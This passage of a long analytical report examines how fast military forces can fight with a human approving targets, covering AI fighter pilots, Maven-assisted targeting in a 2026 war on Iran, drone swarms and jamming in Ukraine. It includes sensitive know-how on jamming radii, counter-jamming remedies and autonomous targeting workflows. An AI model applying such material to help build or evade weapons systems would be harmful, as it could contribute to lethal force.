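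Michael may instead have meant the short period in which an orbiting interceptor can reach a missile, perhaps while the missile's engine is still burning. That would make his case much stronger, because the period starts soon after launch and detection uses up part of it. Even then, a person could authorise the shield in advance, at the start of a crisis, much as a captain does with Phalanx.

Accounts of the scenario differ. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports an exchange from early December in which the scenario was hypersonic missiles heading for American soil. A defence official described an intercontinental ballistic missile to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reported that Anthropic says it had agreed to missile-defence use. A ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, so a 20-second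 decision would take up about 1% of the flight, as in the half-hour strike, although the period in which an interceptor can reach the missile might still be short.

Michael has two better arguments for automatic fire than the time it saves. He said that a human operator may be unable to identify the target by eye, so waiting for the operator adds delay and little judgement. He also considered automatic fire low-risk because the target is in space and heading for the people shooting at it. Both arguments work well for a warhead halfway through its flight, but less well just after launch, when a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile and somebody who knows the launch schedule may be able to tell them apart.

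Most of the shield's possible targets would fly within the atmosphere. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) summarises Trump's order as calling for defences against aircraft, cruise missiles and drones as well as ballistic and hypersonic missiles. A computer that mistakes an airliner for a bomber kills everyone on board, a far worse error than wasting an interceptor on a decoy warhead.

### AI pilots in simulators

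Air combat has produced the best-known contest between a machine and a person. Eight teams spent less than a year teaching programs to dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range, for a competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The final was in August 2020. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated fights.

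The score alone doesn't show how much of the program's win came from speed. The pilot, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, and the aircraft could use only their guns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The program corrected its flying far faster than he could. But it ignored training rules that Banger had practised for years, such as keeping at least 500 feet from the other aircraft.

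The AI knew exactly where both aircraft were and what they were doing, which Aviation Today (2020) pointed out never happens in actual combat. A real pilot can lose sight of the enemy behind a wing or in the sun. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, spoke of a "limited environment", and The Next Web (2020) quotes him as saying that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed".

Banger never hit his opponent, but he lasted longer each round as he dropped the standard rules and tried to learn from the program's style. His reflexes can't have improved much in one afternoon, so tactics probably accounted for part of the gap. The sample is also small, with only five fights against one pilot. A program that won 55% of such fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty.

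### AI pilots in real aircraft

The next step was the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Software first did so in late 2022, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, an officer says the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second apart. A pilot who had to approve each turn by radio would be too slow for such a fight.

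The Air Force classified who won the real dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The software consistently beat human pilots in earlier simulations, but those simulations left out the rules against overstressing the airframe, which the team added before the real flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. These flights are therefore good evidence that software can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without crashing it, but they give the public no evidence that it fights better than a person does.

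Pilots of fighters with modern missiles usually prefer to shoot from beyond visual range. Between May 28 and June 3, 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Helsing's program Centaur controlling its manoeuvres. On the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D, which it tracked with sensor data, according to Breaking Defense. Centaur brought the aircraft into position and then "cued the pilot to fire" simulated weapons (Saab, 2025). This Gripen is a good example of force B because the pilot decided on the attack while Centaur flew.

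Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that close-range dogfights between AI-flown fighters had become routine by 2026. Tests had also become less like simulations, where the AI has perfect information. In April 2026 the X-62A used an infrared sensor to follow a crewed T-38 jet, and software steered the X-62A into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The company made both the sensor and the AI, and its announcement doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

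In July DARPA (2026) announced that software had flown an F-16 from the regular fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. Using regular F-16s could help an air force spread the technology faster, since there are many of them and only one X-62A. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war.

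Software has also begun to fly groups of aircraft. On October 26 several of the US Air Force's new combat drones used Shield AI's software to fly in formation and practise tactics against distant aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Shield AI did not disclose how many drones took part. In a separate test an F-22 pilot gave a drone general directions and left the flying to the software.

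### Flying the aircraft and releasing the weapon

All this autonomy is for flying the aircraft. On July 15, 2026, the Air Force announced that one of these drones, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had fired its first missile. The missile had no live warhead, and its target was simulated (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A later fired the same type of missile at another simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

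New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that software in the July test searched for the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then carried out the release. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

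New Atlas attributes this to an American protocol that forbids autonomous release. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such general ban exists. The Air Force chose the restriction for this programme and could presumably choose differently. It plans a fleet of 1,000 such drones, half of them ready for combat by 2032, according to UA.News, so at least for now it is spending its money on force B.

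Giving the order to fire takes up a smaller share of an attack in long-range combat than in a dogfight. Suppose a missile averages 1,000 metres per second and takes a minute to reach a target 60 km away. If a person needs five seconds to give the order, removing that person shortens the attack from 65 seconds to 60, or by about 8%. This percentage probably understates the danger of waiting, because two fighters approaching each other at 300 metres per second each are 3 km closer after those five seconds. An enemy with the same missile who doesn't wait can fire first, and a pilot busy dodging that missile may never fire back.

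But a person can choose the target before the drone is ready to fire. The drone may take two minutes to get into position, and in that time the pilot of a nearby fighter can check the sensor picture and mark a particular aircraft for attack. The software then times the shot. The drone is not fully autonomous, because a human chose the target, but it loses no time when it fires. The same is true in a dogfight, where the target may cross the gun's line of fire for half a second. That is too short for anyone to approve each burst, but a person can approve the target in advance because both sides know who the enemy is before the first turn.

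The pilot could also authorise the drone to attack any aircraft in a certain area for the next ten minutes. This is full autonomy, even though a person has authorised the attack, because the drone chooses which aircraft to shoot at. The Air Force's July announcement also quotes a general who says the drones can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters", a phrase that could cover either arrangement.

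Letting a drone choose its own targets gives no advantage when the pilot has already marked the right aircraft. It saves time if a second enemy aircraft appears from behind a hill and the drone would otherwise have to wait for a new order. But if the second aircraft is a friendly one returning late, the drone may attack it before the pilot can intervene.

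## How fast can a force fight with a human still deciding?

A bombing campaign gives people far more time to decide than a dogfight does, because planners can pick many of the targets days or years in advance. But somebody has to find each target, work out what it is, choose a weapon and write a plan. AI has made this work much faster, but people still approve the targets, so recent campaigns give some idea of how fast force B can fight.

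### What software does before the decision

American planning for air strikes has six steps, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and lists of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for the units.

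The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, shortens several of these steps. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone video. When a user selects one, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result.

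Maven also uses language models, and until recently it used Anthropic's Claude. Defense One describes Claude as a convenient interface that doesn't recommend targets, but Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for the strikes. If so, software now prepares part of the lawyer's work too.

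The largest gain probably comes from sorting sensor data, since analysts could never look at all of it. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, says staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. These are round numbers, and Cukor has a stake in the project. But if they are roughly right, software that did all the gathering would make the work about 33 times as fast without reducing the time people spend on analysis.

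In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported this result but left out operational details because the military still used the system, so outsiders can't check how close the match was. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that work evenly, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

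By 2026 the claims had grown. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media (2026). Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, also gives 5,000, but compares it with fewer than 100 before AI. These numbers are consistent if image recognition raised the rate tenfold and language models raised it another fivefold, as an anonymous official claims in Manson's book. All these figures may come from the same few people. "Process" is also vague, since a person hasn't necessarily approved every target that the software has processed.

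### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Jean-Marc Rickli, an analyst at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that they engaged "as many as 1,000 targets per day" (Gulf News). This was the peak rate, and the averages were lower. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

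It is hard to tell how much of this pace came from software. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs the campaign, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Jewish World Review. The tenfold gain may be in preparing targets rather than hitting them, which also takes aircraft, missiles and fuel that Maven can allocate but not produce.

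Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, according to Rudaw. With 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 52 to 104 hours of work per target to about 5 minutes. The comparison covers only preparation, and it is probably flattering because Palantir sells the software.

Officially, people still chose every target. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and that AI cuts work from hours or days to seconds. Defense One says Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, which is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09. AFP reports, without details, that analysts believe the Americans used some autonomous weapons in Iran. The planned strikes, at least, seem to match force B.

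### How people reviewed the targets

Most of what is publicly known about human review in this war comes from its worst known failure. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but officials involved in it described the findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

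People then reviewed the results. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all handled the Minab target, and they had to get through more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. American doctrine also provides for a separate check of the intelligence behind each target, but only as an "optional process", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). A former official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip this check for the opening day of a war. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

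None of these accounts records how many minutes anyone spent on a target. There is good evidence that people approved the strikes, but very little about how closely they examined the targets.

Analysts also disagree about whether haste caused the failure. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that the compressed schedule removed the time when somebody would have checked the age of the data. Albergotti's sources blame the people who had compiled the target lists over many years. The case for this is fairly strong, because an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not connected to the targeting database, and others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. An extra hour in February would have helped only if someone had used it to get a new satellite image or search the internet, where the school had a website.

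### The price of ten minutes

Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 person-hours, a day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, it would take just over seven people. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 people, a sixteenth of the staff of the 2003 targeting cell.

Reviewers can assess different targets at the same time, and they can finish reviewing fixed targets before a war begins. Removing them from planned strikes would therefore hardly speed up the attack. It would mainly save their salaries, a small expense for a force that fires missiles costing millions of dollars.

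The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. In an eight-hour shift, ten people could have spent almost five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent 29 seconds. Nobody on the team reviewed the school. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning, so more staff might not have been enough.

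Shortening reviews frees few staff. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten seconds each takes under three person-hours, so cutting reviews from ten minutes to ten seconds frees about 20 people on the busiest day of the war. But reviewers then have no time to open a second image. Ten seconds may be long enough to reject a tractor that the software has labelled as a tank, which is useful when Military Times puts Maven's recognition accuracy at roughly 60%, but it isn't long enough to discover that a barracks has become a school. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

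The staffing calculation assumes that commanders delegate approvals and that targets don't move during the review. A general who personally approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

AI assistance can increase the gain from removing the human. Planning daily air missions has traditionally taken 72 hours, and CSET thinks AI would allow the military to reconsider that timetable. A ten-minute human review takes up about 0.2% of those 72 hours. If software cut the whole cycle to one hour and the review still took ten minutes, removing the review would make the cycle 1.2 times as fast. If the cycle fell to 15 minutes, removing it would make the cycle three times as fast. So the case for full autonomy against moving targets could become stronger as force B improves.

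Force B can improve its reviews too. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to the Los Angeles Times. A person can also review a target while the aircraft is on its way, as with the fighter drones.

### Machine planners against human planners

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test how fast software can draft plans. In the second experiment, held that summer, machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The Air Force reported that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in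 an hour, and that these were about as accurate as people's.

The 6,000 solutions work out to about 300 per problem, far more than any commander wants. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take almost 17 hours. Unless the software also ranks its solutions well, most of them are useless. Only 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said one adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

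The third experiment, in September 2025, required longer plans. Six company teams and one Air Force team took part, with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the main results for the Air Force. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

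The comparison was rather unfair to the people, as Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, largely acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents shortly beforehand, and the people, unlike the computers, forgot some of what they had read. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general.

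Drafting a plan is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7%. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would still have to connect them to the other 12 steps.

Even if the results are accurate, they measure AI assistance rather than full autonomy. If software drafts a plan in one minute and an officer spends five minutes checking it, the plan is ready in six minutes instead of 19. Removing the officer would save another five minutes, but then 3 of every 100 plans carried out would be unworkable. The experiment did not test whether officers would catch those three. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests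 that she found things to fix.

### One operator and many drones

Drone attacks leave less time for review than planned strikes. A person who needs ten seconds to approve each attack can approve 360 an hour if the requests arrive exactly ten seconds apart.

Targets don't appear at regular intervals. If they appear at random, the average wait before a review begins is *ρs*/(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *s* is the time each review takes and *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that reviews fill. With 10-second reviews, an operator who gets 180 requests an hour is busy half the time, and the average wait is 5 seconds. At 324 requests an hour the wait is 45 seconds, and at 342 it is 95. An operator who has to respond quickly therefore needs a lot of idle time.

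Delays are longer when many drones find targets at once. If 20 drones find 20 different targets simultaneously, a single operator's last decision comes after 200 seconds, by which time a truck moving at 10 metres per second is 2 km away. With five operators, the last decision comes after 40 seconds. A force can hire enough operators for the busiest minute, but most of them will be idle for the rest of the hour.

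If all the drones attack the same target, one approval is enough. The Russian state corporation Rostec says it has tested a system in which one operator controls ten drones. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* reports that one drone finds a target and sends the coordinates to the others, and the whole group attacks after the operator confirms the target. Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that the software decides the order of attack and which drone checks the damage. Rostec's ten-to-one ratio therefore doesn't mean that one person judged ten targets.

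Drones can also wait near the fighting while a person chooses targets. With Pasika, a Ukrainian system, small drones fly themselves to an area and circle until the operator tells them what to strike. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* quotes a Ukrainian operator who found Pasika highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones. This is an example of force B coping with many targets at once, although it comes from a single user.

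The number of drones per operator in actual combat is still small. Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, has fielded a group of one scout and two bombers under one operator. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it by themselves. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, has one pilot run a raid by five bombers. Even these ratios would be a big change for units that now need several people for each drone.

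Ukrainian units also use group control to deliver cargo. An operator marks an area on a map, software plans the routes, and the drones fly there without satellite navigation. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes, and one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The manual stage limits how many deliveries each operator can make. If it takes three minutes, one person can complete at most 20 an hour, however many drones are in the air. Bombers that need a pilot for the final approach have the same limit. Terminal guidance can remove it while a person still picks the target.

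Claims about much larger swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with each other) deserve more doubt. The 200 drones that one operator controlled on Chinese television flew in formation and divided up tasks, which is much easier than judging 200 targets. In Ukraine, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said in May that swarms were still in the test phase, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, said he did not yet trust the technology to decide whether a target matters and wanted people to stay in control. The head of The Fourth Law, which makes autonomy software for drones, called swarms "completely overrated".

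Almost all these ratios of drones to operators come from manufacturers and users, who have good reason to report large ones. They are also weak evidence of how well an operator judges targets as the number of drones grows. Combat evidence reasonably supports at most about three to five drones per operator, while the only support for 10 to 25 comes from the manufacturers' own tests.

Adding operators does not help a drone that has lost its radio link. If jamming has cut off half the drones by the time they find a target, no number of operators can approve attacks by that half.

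## What has autonomy added for drones under jamming in Ukraine?

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and the other carrying commands to it. If either signal disappears, the pilot can no longer aim.

### How jamming stops a piloted drone

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses. The drone's receiver picks up the noise together with the pilot's commands, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver cannot separate them.

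A jammer doesn't need an especially powerful transmitter, because it is usually much closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 8 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 400 metres from it, its noise reaches the drone 400 times as strongly as the pilot's commands.

A good radio can pick out a signal from noise much stronger than itself, but only up to a point. Suppose the jammer's transmitter is *P* times as powerful as the pilot's, and the link fails once the noise is *K* times as strong as the commands. If the pilot is a distance *D* from the drone, the jammer cuts the link within a radius of

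*r* = *D*√(*P*/*K*).

If *D* is 8 km, *P* is 10 and *K* is 1,000 (invented numbers), the link fails 800 metres from the jammer. Hills, trees and directional antennas make the real boundary much less regular. A diving drone also tends to drop out of the pilot's line of sight, so the pilot can lose the picture in the last seconds even without jamming.

Satellite navigation is easier to jam because its signals come from about 20,000 km away and arrive very faint. A pilot who steers by camera over a few kilometres can often do without it, but a drone that has to find a depot 150 km away needs another way to navigate.

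The position of the jammers matters as much as their power. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia placed jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. The complaint appears in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a sceptical review by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. A jammer beside the target cuts the link at the end of the flight, but one at the front line can cut it before the pilot has seen a target.

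### How software finishes the flight

Terminal guidance software stores an image of the object the pilot marked on the screen, finds that object in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep it centred, with or without a link to the pilot.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes simple tracking software on Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. The software follows a moving patch of the picture that contrasts with the background. It doesn't determine whether the patch is a tank or a tractor, so only the operator identifies the target.

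On Ukrainian drones, the software typically takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, or 5 to 50 seconds of flight at 20 metres per second. The pilot has to mark the target before the drone enters the jammer's radius. If the link fails at 800 metres, the pilot can lock on in time with a camera that works from 1,000 metres, but not with one that has to be within 300 metres. Cameras with too short a range may have been common, since a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

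Visual navigation helps earlier in the flight. The drone's computer works out its position without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land in its camera picture with stored satellite images. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that this can fail where shelling has changed the landscape too much for the stored images to match.

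Navigation and target selection are separate tasks. An operator can pick a bridge or a fuel depot from a map before launch, and visual navigation can then guide the drone there without a radio link. A drone can also cross a jammed area by itself and regain contact with its pilot on the other side. Jamming requires software to choose the target only if nobody could have chosen it before launch and the link fails before anyone can mark it.

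### What the hit rates measure

The best-known figures come from a March 2025 CSIS report. It found that drones with this kind of software hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for manually controlled drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

CSIS called this a three- or four-fold gain, but that is true only for units that started at 20%. For units that started at 10%, the gain would be seven- or eight-fold. CSIS also says that one or two guided drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. Needing eight or nine drones for each hit implies a starting rate of about 12%, near the bottom of CSIS's range.

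In 2024, a Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher baseline hit rate for drones without AI. He said that most units hit with 30 to 50% of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10%, and he forecast about 80% with AI. That would multiply the hit rate by 1.6 to 2.7 for most units and by eight for a new pilot starting at 10%. The two sources roughly agree on the hit rate of guided drones, though the official's figure is a forecast, but they differ widely on the hit rate of human pilots.

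Some of the gain from terminal guidance probably has nothing to do with jamming. Breaking Defense mentions pilots who are tired, badly trained or shaking with fear, and who can miss even with a perfect radio link. A force with better-trained pilots would gain less.

The guided drones were also rare when CSIS collected its figures. Ukraine had ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and CSIS could confirm AI guidance on only 10,000 of them, though it cautioned that the real number might be much higher. If the best units got the guided drones, or if units saved them for clear targets in good weather, the comparison overstates the software's benefit. A fair test would randomly assign both kinds of drone to the same pilots, against similar targets on the same days. No such test appears to be public, and neither does any independent hit rate from 2026.

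Multiplying these numbers can also overstate the gain. CSIS estimated that Kyiv wanted about half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, the whole fleet scores 2.5 times as many hits, well below the twelve-fold increase in killing power that Breaking Defense concluded Kyiv's plan would easily bring.

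All of these figures compare force B with force A, because a person still chose each target. CSIS's figures imply that terminal guidance adds 50 to 70 hits per hundred drones, but they don't measure what happens when no person chooses the target.

### Glitches, then mass use

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. Its evidence included footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet attack drone with an automatic lock-on mode locked onto an armoured vehicle, but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but small four-rotor drones had trouble getting close enough to a target and following it if it moved.

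Outsiders can easily overestimate how much the software did in a given strike. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, has credited the drone with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS the flight path looked more like a person steering. However, a Lancet operator has described a feature called "Ira" that, once switched on for the final approach, "takes over and does the job".

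The institute's conclusion was reasonable when it appeared, but it soon became outdated. By April 2026 every mass-produced version of the Molniya had basic AI functions, and Russian forces had reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025. They launched about 400 Lancets that month. A Lancet costs around $50,000 by common estimates, while the first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300.

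*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread in Ukraine too, first to short-range drones during 2025 and then, in the spring of 2026, to "middle strike" drones, which fly up to about 200 km behind the front. Axe cites Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disillusioned by how easily jamming stopped its drones. Axe thinks AI has since "largely solved" that problem.

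That may be too strong, since a drone that resists jamming still faces other defences. Russian crews, for instance, have painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the recognition software. But the spread of terminal guidance is good evidence that it helps. Armies at war don't usually keep buying a component by the hundred thousand if it makes no difference, although they might buy it long before anyone has measured how much it helps.

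### Cables, relays and better radios

While machine vision was still unreliable, both armies turned to a much simpler remedy, the fibre-optic drone. It unrolls a thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so radio jamming does not affect them and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. Russian forces caused serious problems for Ukraine with these drones from mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still racing to catch up in production, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

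The main drawback of fibre-optic cable is its weight. If the cable and its spool weigh 100 grams per kilometre, a drone that can lift 3 kg can carry 2 kg of explosive with 10 km of cable and none with 30 km. Bondar also says that cable reduces payload and endurance, and gives this as one reason for putting lock-on software in the Molniya, which has a range of 30 to 80 km depending on the model. Each fibre-optic drone also needs its own operator for the whole flight, as Calibre Defence points out, so a unit can't launch more drones at once than it has pilots.

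A relay brings the transmitter closer, so *D* in the formula for the jammer's radius becomes the distance from the relay to the drone. If a second drone repeats the pilot's signal from 2 km away instead of 8 km, the radius shrinks from 800 metres to 200. A better radio raises *K* instead, and one that tolerates ten times as much noise reduces the radius from 800 metres to about 250. Either change would keep the pilot connected long enough to use the camera that has to be within 300 metres to lock on, and a person would still choose the target.

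The enemy can buy a stronger jammer or attack the relays. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit founded in August 2024, has concentrated on hitting antennas and satellite terminals as well as drones, and Bondar reports that it has become increasingly good at this.

Satellite links work over the horizon. The Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version of the Molniya drone, reportedly uses Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and costs about $5,000, including its better camera. Putting such equipment on every expendable $300 strike drone would make little sense, but one reconnaissance drone can find targets for many of them.

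Russia has also used Ukraine's own mobile phone network. Early versions of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to Calibre Defence's summary of Ukrainian military intelligence findings. Jamming that link disrupts the phones of everyone nearby, but the phone company might find and block the card instead.

These remedies compete with full autonomy as much as terminal guidance does. Cable works best close to the front, while satellite links are more useful far behind it. It is hard to say how many drones of each kind the two armies use, because units change equipment within months and both governments have reasons to keep the totals secret.

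### Who chose the Hornets' targets?

The largest reported use of AI targeting is Ukraine's Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence-intelligence company Janes in September, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". The drone's maker, Perennial Autonomy, developed that system. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the company as Project Eagle.

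This count of launches comes from one source and doesn't include a hit rate or show who chose the targets. Janes's reference book credits the Hornet with autonomous "detection, tracking, and engagement", which could describe either a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own or one whose software highlights a truck and then waits for an operator to accept it.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the defence ministry's general description of how AI works on Ukraine's middle-strike drones. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. The onboard computer then takes over, compares the terrain with satellite images, and looks for military equipment in the video. Once it recognises a valid target, it puts a tracking marker on it and steers the drone into a dive. This description does not settle what autonomy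 has added under jamming.

This sequence includes no step in which a person approves the vehicle as a target. Taken literally, it describes full autonomy, because a person chose only the square. The ministry may have left out a step it considered obvious. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

Whether a drone needs a link to an operator or software that can choose targets depends partly on what it is attacking. An operator can select a fuel depot before launch, so the drone needs neither. But much of the middle-strike campaign has been against supply convoys, and nobody can pick a particular truck that far ahead. A drone flying 150 km at 100 km/h takes an hour and a half, during which a truck at 50 km/h covers 75 km. Either an operator chose the truck near the end of the flight, over a link that had survived until then, or the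 software chose it.

Rozouvan quotes a Russian security source who told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while some, aimed at high-value targets, remain under active control. A drone on a programmed route to a fixed target has a human in the loop, since a person chose the target before launch. The source was talking about Ukraine's drones as a whole, so one can't tell how many of the Hornets fall into each group.

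Ukraine is at least testing software that makes the choice itself. Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are trying out such systems in Crimea. In May 2025, when he was digital minister, Fedorov announced a "mother drone" that could carry two small attack drones up to 300 km and find targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was.

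### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

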